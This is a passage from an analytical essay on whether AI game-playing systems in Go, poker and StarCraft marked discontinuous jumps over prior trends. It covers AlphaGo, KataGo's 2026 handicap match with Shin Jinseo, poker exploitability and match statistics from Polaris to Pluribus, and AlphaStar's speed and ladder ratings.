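That answer may seem too low, given that programs still struggled with four stones in 2015. It is low because the formula measures AlphaGo's position against the past trend, and so subtracts the four years since Zen's record. We can also measure AlphaGo's lead over its rivals by asking how long they would have needed to catch Lee from their 2015 level. Closing that gap of 3½ stones would have taken about two and a half years at the 2008–2012 rate, five at the long-run rate and thirteen and a half at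 the slow one.

### What outsiders couldn't see

Two papers in December 2014 gave some warning. Clark and Storkey trained a neural network that predicted a strong player's next move in 41% to 44% of positions, better than earlier methods. Ten days later DeepMind released a network that was right 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that programs had been learning move patterns from human games since 2007, but with a much higher error rate.

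Neither result appeared on a graph of playing strength, because predicting moves isn't the same as winning. But people who read the papers had ten months' notice that a central part of the problem was getting easier. Silver and colleagues reported that by the time of the AlphaGo paper, DeepMind's networks could play as well as the best Monte Carlo programs without looking ahead. Lee and colleagues considered the value network the key to AlphaGo's strength.

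Judging by the opponents it beat, AlphaGo also gained 2⅓ stones in the five months between its two matches, which would have taken more than three years at the long-run rate. The gain is uncertain because each match shows only AlphaGo's minimum strength at the time, but the engineers' view of the October version suggests that much of the gain was real.

AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 3,140 in October and a rating of 3,590 in 2016 on a separate ranking by Rémi Coulom. Lee and colleagues warn that the two systems differ, so the 450-point difference doesn't measure progress. Coulom's 2016 ranking placed AlphaGo between Ke Jie, who had 3,624 points, and Lee Sedol, who had 3,525.

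The public record therefore has two data points for a program that was changing month by month. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of research notes, raises the questions of whether Go strength also jumped inside DeepMind, how many designs the company tried, and how good the second-best one was. The published ratings can't settle whether there was an internal jump. If each version was a little better than the last, much of the jump comes from DeepMind keeping the intermediate versions private. If one change suddenly added several stones of strength, DeepMind's own researchers would have seen a jump too.

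### Rivals, Master and Zero

Zen reached 7 dan on KGS the day after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. One forum user doubted the rank because most of Zen's games were handicap games against weaker players, but two days later the same user reported that Zen had beaten two players at each of 6, 7 and 8 dan. Zen's programmers can't have copied a paper published only the day before. But programmers had begun to consider neural networks for Go in late 2014, according to computer-go.info, so Zen may have benefited from the same idea as AlphaGo.

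Zen's results against professionals improved quickly during 2016, though not consistently. It beat a 9-dan professional with three handicap stones in March and another with two in July, but it also lost twice with two stones to Chou Chun-hsun that summer. Later that year it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, also a 9 dan. A team other than DeepMind's had therefore won an even game against a 9-dan professional within a year of the Seoul match. Zen's programmers had DeepMind's paper to learn from by then, so this doesn't show how soon they would have managed it alone.

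AlphaGo kept beating top professionals. In January 2017 the British Go Association reported that a version called Master had won all 60 of its online games against them, though with short time limits. In May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Because it won every game, these results don't set an upper limit on its strength.

DeepMind revealed AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It started with only the rules and trained for 40 days by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. That would be about a stone and a half at the earlier conversion rate, but games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate the difference in strength.

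Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, based on AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over the version that beat Ke Jie in May. That version's three wins over Ke Jie don't prove that it was the better player, but if it would have won more than 11% of a long series against him, AlphaGo Zero should have won more than half. Grace concludes that programs took over 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. They covered the last part, from Zen's 5½ dan to clear superiority over every professional, in about five years.

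### A decade or a few years

Silver and colleagues wrote in the AlphaGo paper that people had expected AlphaGo's feat to take another decade. That decade was a forecast and did not measure how fast Go programs had been improving. On the day the paper came out, however, Eliezer Yudkowsky read it as showing a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go, and he credited Silver and colleagues with that observation.

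The forecast of a decade can still be defended as an extrapolation from recent results. At the end of 2015, the previous three or four years showed programs stuck at a four-stone handicap. At a quarter of a stone a year, closing the remaining 3½ stones to the best professionals would have taken until nearly 2030.

Yudkowsky later argued more broadly, in a passage Issawiki reproduces, that AlphaGo broke the trend with only a little innovation beyond earlier AI technology. He said one could list many technical precursors, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". He is largely right about the graph of public results. The move-prediction networks of 2014 were an important precursor, but they did not show up in programs' results against professionals until 2016.

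The longer record supports the other reading, that AlphaGo came a few years early. Go programs had stalled before, between 1997 and the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search, and then gained more than five stones in under four years. A forecaster who knew this history had little reason to expect the second stall to last until 2030. Zen's rise to 7 dan suggests that the stall was ending even without AlphaGo. Starting from 2015, other programs would have needed about five years to catch Lee at the long-run rate, or three and a half at Bostrom's rate of one dan a year.

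Bostrom used that same rate to get "about a decade". The rate and the forecast are inconsistent on Wedd's scale, where only 3½ stones separated the best programs from a 9-dan professional. Bostrom may have counted each professional grade as a full dan instead of a third of one. If so, some of the belief that AlphaGo arrived a decade early comes from confusing two rank systems that both use the term "dan".

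People who accept that AlphaGo was a large jump can also disagree about what it implies. According to Issawiki's summary, the economist Robin Hanson argues that Go resembles a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do many things well. A sudden gain at Go would then be weak evidence about whether AI could improve as suddenly at everything. This objection doesn't depend on how many years ahead of the trend AlphaGo was.

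### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

A three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 gives a recent measure of the gap between people and machines. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, received two handicap stones against KataGo, an open-source program by the American researcher David Wu. 이 (2026) reports in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* that Shin had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报 (2026) reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

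Shin chose the handicap himself. He said that beating today's programs on even terms was impossible, that three stones would probably favour him and that two were worth a try. The organisers paid him 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win, with a car if he won at least twice, so he had good reason to take the games seriously.

Shin lost the first game on 17 July, then won the second by 4½ points on 19 July and the third by 11½ points on 21 July. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), observers had thought before the match that even one win would be a success, and KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026), 천 described Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

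PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the two-stone handicap, so a reader could conclude that people had caught up again. Two stones are a large advantage at this level. 羊城晚报 put them at about 17 points, far more than the margin of either of Shin's wins.

If we count Shin as 9 dan, the three games tested KataGo at 10½ dan on Wedd's scale. KataGo's win makes a level below 9½ dan slightly improbable, and its losses make a level above 11½ dan slightly improbable. The same method puts AlphaGo between 8 and 10 dan in March 2016, because it beat Lee four games to one. KataGo was therefore probably stronger relative to Shin than AlphaGo was relative to Lee, but the ranges overlap.

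The 2026 result may understate the usual gap. KataGo had little time per move, and Korean professionals train with it more than with any other program. *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reports that Shin had prepared his strategy for the second game for more than a month. Lee had no chance to practise against AlphaGo before their match. A direct comparison would need a game between Shin and AlphaGo, but Google refused one proposed during Demis Hassabis's visit to Korea in April 2026.

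## Poker: winnings per hand and distance from perfect play

Researchers judge a poker program by how much it wins from particular opponents, or by how much a perfect opponent could win from it. The two measures can rank the same programs in opposite orders, and luck makes winnings hard to interpret. Poker has no long-running Elo list like those for chess programs.

### The two measures

Researchers report winnings in *milli-big-blinds per hand* (mbb/hand). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets at the start of a hand, and a milli-big-blind is a thousandth of it. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, the average of 1,000 in one seat and 500 in the other. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives 50 mbb/hand as the least a professional should aim to win.

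*Exploitability* is how much a fixed strategy would lose per hand to an opponent who knew it completely and responded perfectly. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. They break even against an opponent who chooses at random. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the strategy's exploitability is a quarter of a point per game. Choosing all three equally often reduces it to zero. If both players do this, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

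One seat in two-player poker has an advantage, so researchers average over both:

exploitability = (b₁ + b₂)/2

Here b₁ and b₂ are the perfect opponent's average winnings from each seat. For years nobody could calculate them for a full-sized game. Even *limit* hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ possible states. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues estimated in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011) that examining each state once would take ten years at three billion states a second. They found a way to evaluate all of a player's possible hidden cards together, which reduced the work to just over a day on 72 processors.

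They then measured the exploitability of several entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, which has pitted programs against each other since 2006. Rockhopper won the limit event that repeatedly eliminates the weakest program. It beat the University of Alberta's Hyperborean by only 3 mbb/hand, yet its exploitability was 300 mbb/hand and Hyperborean's was 135. PULPO, which won the event for the largest total winnings, had an exploitability of 399. A competition win was therefore poor evidence that a program was close to perfect play.

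### How many hands a fair test needs

The 95% margin of error on average winnings is about 1.96 × s/√n, where n is the number of hands and s is the standard deviation of a single hand's result. In limit hold'em, s is about five big blinds. A match of 100,000 hands therefore has a margin of ±31 mbb/hand, and *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports the same figure. Confirming an advantage of 50 mbb/hand would take about 38,000 hands.

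*No-limit* hold'em, the game Libratus played, requires many more hands. The published significance levels of the matches below imply that s was about 14 big blinds, so confirming the same advantage would take around 300,000 hands.

Organisers can remove some of the luck by playing each deal twice with the cards swapped, a method called duplicate scoring. A technique called AIVAT removes more by estimating how much each new card, and each random choice by the program, helped or hurt, then subtracting those amounts from the result. The lucky and unlucky changes average out to zero, so subtracting them doesn't favour either side. In DeepStack's matches, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which reduces the number of hands needed about 44-fold.

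### Limit hold'em: from Polaris to Cepheus

In July 2007 the Alberta group's program Polaris played limit hold'em against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. It won one session, drew one and lost two. The humans finished $395 ahead, or about 10 mbb/hand over 3,990 hands. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no significant difference in skill. It is also unclear how good the opponents were. Wise, in *Representing mankind*, wrote that "the poker world questioned the selections" and that hardly anyone in poker had heard of Eslami.

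An improved Polaris played seven people in 2008, including several successful professionals, and won three matches, lost two and drew one. The scores in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* add up to a lead of 195 big blinds over about 6,000 hands, or 33 mbb/hand. If duplicate scoring removed as much luck as it did in later matches between programs, the margin of error was about ±50 mbb/hand, so Polaris may have been lucky. Johnson (2008) nevertheless wrote in *AI Beats Human Poker Champions*, published in EE Times, that Polaris had dealt humanity "a decisive blow".

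Exploitability gives a much clearer record of the same years. Bowling and colleagues measured how far earlier programs were from perfect play and how much those programs lost to Cepheus, which essentially solved the game.

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb/hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/hand, ±3 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
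| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 program did better than its predecessor against Cepheus but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate parts, which allowed finer detail but did not guarantee that the parts fitted together.

From 2007 the Alberta programs used *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a form of self-play. For each action at every decision point, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better it would have done by choosing that action. It chooses actions with positive regret more often. Over many rounds its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Early programs could only do this for a simplified game, or *abstraction*, that treated similar hands as identical.

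Cepheus used a faster variant on the whole game, which has roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a perfect player could play Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, and still not be statistically sure of having an advantage. In 1997 the computer scientists Koller and Pfeffer wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". They may have had larger games in mind, as two-player limit hold'em is the smallest form that people play competitively.

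Whether Cepheus was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. Between 2007 and 2012 the lowest exploitability fell by about a third each year. On that exponential trend, the fall from 37 to 0.986 mbb/hand would have taken nine years. It took two, so Cepheus was seven years ahead. On a linear trend through the same points, it was about a year behind, because exploitability was already close to its minimum of zero. Cepheus was a large advance toward solving the game, but it beat the 2012 program by only 9 mbb/hand.

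### No-limit hold'em: from Claudico to Pluribus

Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so programmers had to simplify the game drastically. Tartanian7, a program from Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University, won the annual no-limit competition in 2014. Sandholm described the technology to Card Player as "a bit of a nuclear weapon for poker".

An improved version called Claudico played four specialists over 80,000 hands in April and May 2015, with duplicate scoring. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that one of them, Doug Polk, had ranked himself first in the world, Dong Kim second, Bjorn Li third and Jason Les in the top ten. Other players also ranked Polk first. Claudico lost by 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb/hand. The result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, which implies a margin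 of error of roughly ±100 mbb/hand.

Some of Claudico's worst mistakes came from rounding bet sizes. It had prepared responses to only a few sizes and treated any other bet as one of those. In one hand it had put in 10,000 chips, nearly half its stack, but had counted only about 7,000 of them, so it folded when calling was clearly better. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, points out that a different rounding rule wouldn't have solved the problem, because the program could store only a limited number of bet sizes.

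DeepStack, by researchers in Alberta and Prague, avoided most of this rounding. Before every action it worked out a new strategy for its exact situation, looking only a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what came after. In November and December 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won 492 mbb/hand, or 486 after AIVAT. The AIVAT figure was more than 20 standard deviations above zero, so its margin of error was under ±50.

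That large margin was probably due as much to the opponents' poor play as to DeepStack's skill. They lost almost two-thirds as much as if they had folded every hand. The players had identified themselves as professionals, but Brown and Sandholm (2017) object that they weren't specialists in the two-player game. Only the top three received prizes, and 22 of the 33 didn't finish the 3,000 hands requested. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won an estimated 394 mbb/hand. It beat the best of them by 70 mbb/hand, which wasn't statistically significant.

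Libratus, which Sandholm and Brown built as the successor to Claudico, won its January 2017 match by 147 mbb/hand. It beat each of the four specialists individually, and the reported p-value of 0.0002 implies a margin of error of about ±80 mbb/hand. The players had an incentive to play well, since $120,000 of the $200,000 in prize money depended on their results relative to each other.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Exploitability is less useful there, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect against losing when there are more than two players. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. Pluribus won 48 mbb/hand after AIVAT adjustment, with a standard error of 25. That was significant on the one-sided test they used,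 but it would have narrowly missed significance on a two-sided test at the 95% level.

| Program and year | Game | Human opponents | Hands | Program's winnings (mbb/hand) | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | Limit, two players | Two professionals | 3,990 | −10 | ±60 |
| Polaris, 2008 | Limit, two players | Seven players | About 6,000 | +33 | ±50 |
| Claudico, 2015 | No-limit, two players | Four leading specialists | 80,000 | −92 | ±100 |
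| DeepStack, 2016 | No-limit, two players | 33 professionals, not specialists | 44,852 | +486 | Under ±50 |
| Libratus, 2017 | No-limit, two players | Four leading specialists | 120,000 | +147 | ±80 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | No-limit, six players | 13 professionals | 10,000 | +48 | ±49 |

### Was the swing from Claudico to Libratus a jump?

Between May 2015 and January 2017, the Carnegie Mellon programs went from losing 92 mbb/hand to winning 147, an improvement of 239. The combined margin of error is about ±130, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck alone, but its size is uncertain.

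The opponents also changed. Kim and Les played in both matches, but Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay replaced Polk and Li, two of the three highest-ranked players on Polk's list. If the 2017 team was weaker, some of the swing came from the change of players. The discontinuity formula doesn't apply either way, because Claudico's match was the first of its kind, so there is no earlier trend to compare with.

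The annual competition fills part of the gap. It didn't take place in 2015, and the organisers had to correct the 2016 results because a software error had left the top programs with an effective sample of only two, according to their notice *ACPC 2016*. After extra matches, Baby Tartanian8, also by Brown and Sandholm, was first and Slumbot second. Baby Tartanian8 led its two closest rivals by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/hand.

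Brown and Sandholm then tested several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8:

| Version of Libratus | Winnings against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Precomputed strategy only | −8 ± 15 |
| Precomputed strategy, with unlikely actions removed | +18 ± 21 |
| Also solving later rounds during play, for bet sizes Baby Tartanian8 knew | +59 ± 28 |
| Full version | +63 ± 28 |

Libratus's precomputed strategy was no better than the previous champion, and most of the gain came from its calculations during play. The full version used *nested subgame solving*, which repeats the calculation whenever the opponent makes an unexpected bet. In a small test game, exploitability was 119 mbb/hand with this method and 1,465 mbb/hand when the bet was instead rounded to a size in the precomputed strategy.

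A lead of 63 mbb/hand over the last champion is much smaller than a swing of 239 mbb/hand against people. The two figures cover different periods, but the difference probably has another cause too. Human specialists look for weaknesses and keep attacking them, whereas other programs mostly play a fixed strategy, so fixing weaknesses would help far more against people. Moravčík and colleagues report that a simple method of attack could win more than 3,000 mbb/hand from leading competition programs. The same method found no weakness in DeepStack, although that doesn't prove it had none.

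The new methods also had visible precursors. Claudico already solved the last betting round during play, and Polk told Ganzfried that this was the strongest part of its game. Researchers had published safer ways to do this by 2014, and the DeepStack and Libratus teams independently extended the idea to unexpected bets at about the same time. The evidence suggests that programs improved rapidly at no-limit play against people, but there is no sound way to convert that improvement into a number of years ahead of a trend.

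### How people reported the 2017 match

The press release that HPCwire carried in January 2017 said Libratus had "made history" by beating four of the world's best players, which is a fair description of the result. A later account by Carnegie Mellon University gets the scale of the win badly wrong. It converts 147 mbb/hand into "14.7 big blinds per game", but the correct figure is 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. It also rounds the final lead of $1,766,250 in chips up to "more than $1.8 million".

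These accounts celebrate a first win over top players but don't describe it as a decade early. Few dated forecasts would have supported that description. In the 2016 survey, the researchers' median forecast was that an AI able to win the World Series of Poker was less than four years away. Progress in poker was also more public than AlphaGo's. Followers of the game had seen Polaris lose and then win, and Sandholm's group lose to a similar team less than two years before Libratus.

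The poker results are also harder to retell than the Go match. Poker has no single champion whose defeat would show that programs had surpassed people, and a margin in mbb/hand means little to most readers. The credit is split between two programs, because DeepStack beat professionals first but Libratus beat stronger ones.

### Language models at the poker table

In published tests, general language models haven't played poker as well as the best specialised programs. The best program to measure them against is GTO Wizard AI, which beat Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models against GTO Wizard AI in two-player no-limit hold'em. The models were given detailed written rules for poker but no special training.

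With these rules, GPT-5.5 lost 57 ± 21 mbb/hand, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 80 ± 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 87 ± 64. The rules reduced the models' losses by 49% to 61%, so without them the models lost between about 110 and 220 mbb/hand. All three lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot, the 2018 champion, did. That suggests they might beat Slumbot, but it isn't certain, because a program that does well against one opponent can do badly against another. The three models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

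Other tests are less informative. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026) compares language models with older algorithms over 50 deals, each played from both seats. Even with this duplicate scoring, 100 hands of limit hold'em leave a margin of around ±400 mbb/hand, which could hide the difference between a professional and a poor amateur. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat eight other chatbots. Because the chatbots played only each other, the result can't be compared with the scores of people or specialised programs.

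## StarCraft: ladder ratings and disputed conditions

AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. Ten months later, a version that played under tighter limits was rated slightly below TLO, one of the two. AlphaStar's lead over earlier programs therefore depends heavily on the conditions of play, and the record of those programs is too poor to convert that lead into years of progress.

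### Bots before AlphaStar

The original StarCraft came out in 1998 with a built-in computer opponent that cheated by always using information about the other player's actions that the game normally hides. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, concluded from private conversations with programmers that, from the start, people could probably have written a program, or *bot*, that beat beginners without cheating.

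Programmers had no good way to connect a bot to the game until 2009, when volunteers released an interface for Brood War, the 1998 expansion. A yearly contest between bots began in 2010 at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games. Churchill (2016) explains in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* that the interface put no limit on the number of actions. The organisers banned only tricks the game's designers hadn't intended, such as walking soldiers over walls. Overmind, from the University of California, Berkeley, won the first contest with flying units. Its makers didn't enter it in 2011 because they had found that early attacks beat it easily.

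Strong human players also took on the best bots, and won every game in these four events:

| Year | Human player | Bots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Oriol Vinyals, a former tournament player | Skynet | 2–0 |
| 2012 | Bakuryu, one of the best players outside Korea | Skynet | 2–0 |
| 2015 | Djem5, one of the best players outside Korea | tscmoo, ZZZKBot and UAlbertaBot | 7–0 |
| 2017 | Song Byung-gu, a Korean professional | Four bots | 4–0 |

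ZZZKBot had come second of 22 bots in 2015 by attacking as early as possible in every game. Djem5 stopped the attack easily both times. The organisers' report on the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015) adds that some bots had beaten weaker amateurs online, but that people learned to exploit a bot's mistakes after a game or two. It predicted that several bots would easily beat amateurs within "a year or two", but that beating professionals was still a long way off.

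The prediction about amateurs was fairly accurate. At Sejong University in Seoul in 2017, a novice lost to two of three bots, and the third bot lost only because of a programming bug. A mid-level player lost to all three. In *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, Čertický, Churchill and colleagues put the strongest bots at "an amateur human level". They count three bots in Song's match too, but BBC News' *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* counts four, including one from Facebook, and says Song needed 27 minutes to beat them all.

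### The matches against TLO and MaNa

Google DeepMind released an interface for StarCraft II in August 2017. Vinyals, who had beaten Skynet in 2011, led the company's work on the game. On 3 November 2018 someone asked him whether people could play against the new program that day. He answered, "For us, it's still a bit early in the research." Less than six weeks later AlphaStar beat TLO, and a week after that it beat MaNa.

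MaNa had finished about 13th in that year's world championship standings. If AlphaStar had been exactly as good as MaNa, it would have had a 3% chance of winning all five games, so it was probably the better player under those conditions. But MaNa faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so he couldn't learn one opponent's weaknesses, which is how people had usually beaten bots.

In the live game on 24 January 2019, MaNa exploited an obvious failure in unit management to beat the version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considers three explanations for the loss: the camera, too little training, and flaws that earlier versions shared. The new version had trained for only half as long as those that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were mainly responsible,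 but one game isn't enough to establish the cause.

The result doesn't seem to have surprised people much. Of 20 people who answered Korzekwa's informal survey in early 2019, eight had expected a program this good at about that time, seven had expected it later and one sooner. The other four had no expectation. On average, AlphaStar came nine months earlier than expected. The survey is weak evidence because the respondents were mostly Korzekwa's friends and colleagues, and they already knew the result.

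### How fast AlphaStar played

StarCraft players measure speed in *actions per minute* (APM). AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM in the December matches and MaNa averaged 390. TLO averaged 678, but keyboard settings that rapidly repeat commands inflated his figure. Google DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the whole map.

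Average speed doesn't show when a player acts fast or whether the actions matter. Korzekwa divided the second game against MaNa into five-second stretches and found that MaNa peaked at 615 APM and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when most of its actions were precisely timed orders to its army. Korzekwa also added pointless clicks while playing against the built-in opponent, which raised the average from 50 to 130 APM but made no obvious difference to how well the game went.

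Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals to find out how fast people can fight. Their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 APM, and none clearly exceeded 450 once Korzekwa discounted empty or repeated commands. In its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six. Its peak was close to 500 or higher in every game, and it never misclicked. One professional won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215.

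Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics believed. The analysis relied on the judgement of Korzekwa, who isn't an expert player, about which moments counted as combat. The software that extracted the figures also seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when each stretch lasts only five seconds.

Defenders of AlphaStar can reply that earlier bots were much faster and still lost. One of the bots Song beat made 19,000 actions per minute, compared with about 600 for a top player. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues say in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that no earlier bot had beaten even "high-level casual players", although the best ones acted at superhuman speed or saw the whole map at once.

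The reply shows that speed alone wasn't enough to beat a professional, but not that AlphaStar could have won without its speed. AlphaStar may have been the first bot whose strategy was good enough for fast, accurate fighting to decide the game. Testing this required slowing AlphaStar down and having it play again.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

Google DeepMind did this in the second half of 2019. Besides using a camera, the new version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Google DeepMind says one of these actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap is roughly 790 actions per minute (APM) by that count. TLO advised on the limits and approved them, but he also co-wrote the Nature paper that reported the results, so his approval wasn't independent.

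AlphaStar played anonymously on the European ladder against people who had agreed to take part. The final version played 30 games with each race. The win counts below come from the published replays, and the speeds in brackets are for human players.

| Race | MMR | Wins in 30 games | Average APM | APM exceeded 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 205 (234) | 537 (907) |
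| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 200 (260) | 554 (789) |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 259 (317) | 823 (1,663) |

AlphaStar was now slower than people both on average and at its peaks. In some replays from players who believed they had played against it, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute (APM), and these came outside combat.

The ladder's formula for the chance of winning is approximately

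P = Φ(d/568)

As in the Elo formula, d is the rating lead. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that gives the area under the bell curve up to a given point. A 100-point lead gives a 57% chance of winning, compared with an expected score of 64% for the same lead in Elo. For evenly matched players, a point of MMR is worth about half as much as a point of Elo.

To check their calculations, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent games. They got 6,334, and his ladder rating was 6,336. The formula therefore gives AlphaStar a 46% chance of beating TLO as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. A rating based on thirty games has a margin of error of 250 to 300 points, so AlphaStar's Protoss may have been somewhat better than TLO or clearly worse. Either way, the ladder results give no reason to expect another 5–0.

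The "99.8%" figure covers the roughly 90,000 people who had played enough in the preceding months for the European server to place them in a league. The top 0.2% of 90,000 is 180 people, slightly fewer than the 200 in each region who make up the highest league, Grandmaster. Vinyals and colleagues put AlphaStar on average within the top 0.15%, so up to about 135 players on that server alone could still have been better.

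The experiment didn't test how well AlphaStar would play against people who knew its habits. Players identified an earlier version after 50 games, so the researchers cut that trial short and used several accounts in the final trial. Korzekwa found that AlphaStar sometimes trapped itself in its own base with its own buildings, or stuck to a plan that wasn't working. MaNa said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

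In January, versions with and without the camera both exceeded 7,000 MMR on Google DeepMind's internal leaderboard, over 700 points higher than AlphaStar's best result on the ladder. The limits on speed and vision probably explain only part of the gap. The January versions played one race on one map, and games between versions of one program often exaggerate their strength. In later experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that the camera and a much stricter limit on actions each made AlphaStar weaker. A looser limit also made it weaker, perhaps because it spent more of its training on controlling units and less on strategy.

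### Did it take 21 years?

Korzekwa estimates that bots took about 21 years to cross the human range in StarCraft, from 1998 to the December 2018 matches. Korzekwa describes the end point as "high professional" level in the text but as "superhuman" in the table.

The estimate works for professional level. If we reject the December matches because of AlphaStar's speed and view of the map, we can use the ladder results instead, which adds less than a year. The date for superhuman level depends more on the conditions. Even in its best race, AlphaStar had a slightly lower rating than TLO in October 2019, so on equal terms the crossing took longer than 21 years and had no known end date. If bots may play as fast as they like and see the whole map, December 2018 is a more reasonable end point, though a win over the 13th-ranked player doesn't prove that AlphaStar could beat the top-ranked one.

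The starting date is uncertain too, and the 1998 bots would have played the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II. Probably few people tried seriously before the 2009 interface, so the first eleven years are weak evidence of how hard the problem was. Progress was also uneven. Bots took about 19 years to get from beginners to the mid-level player in Seoul, but AlphaStar beat MaNa about a year later.

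### Why we can't measure the jump in years

To measure the jump, we would need the ladder ratings of the best bots before AlphaStar. The yearly contests don't provide them, because the bots played Brood War against each other and almost never against people with known ratings.

The contest results also don't fit on a single scale. In 2011 Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, and UAlbertaBot beat a third bot, Aiur, in 29 of 30. Under the Elo formula, those results imply that Skynet would beat Aiur more than 99% of the time, but Skynet lost 19 of their 30 games. Slides on the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2017) show a cycle that includes the whole top ten, in which each bot beat the next and the last beat the first. A bot could therefore rise in the table by exploiting a few common weaknesses without getting any better against people.

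Ladder ratings are more reliable in this respect. Vinyals and colleagues found that the results of both AlphaStar and strong human players followed the ladder's formula closely. They also trained AlphaStar against opponents used only to find its weaknesses, which should have made it harder to beat with a single trick.

We can still work out how slowly earlier bots must have been improving for AlphaStar to count as a large jump. When it had only learned to imitate human games, AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players. Suppose the best bots of late 2017 were equally good, which is probably generous. The final version averaged 6,053 across the three races, about 2,350 points higher, two years later. By AI Impacts' formula, that gain is a discontinuity of at least ten years if earlier bots had been gaining less than about 200 points a year.

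A bot that gains 200 points should beat its predecessor 64% of the time. Nobody measured the real rate on the ladder, but the best bots may have been improving faster than that. The top three bots in the 2014 contest came seventh, sixth and tenth in 2015. A ten-year jump is therefore plausible but unproven. According to the record, bots lost every game to Song in late 2017, and within two years a bot with roughly human speed and vision played at about a professional level.

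### StarCraft AI since 2019

Google DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete in October 2019, although it had not beaten the world's best player. No later system seems to have done so under comparable limits.

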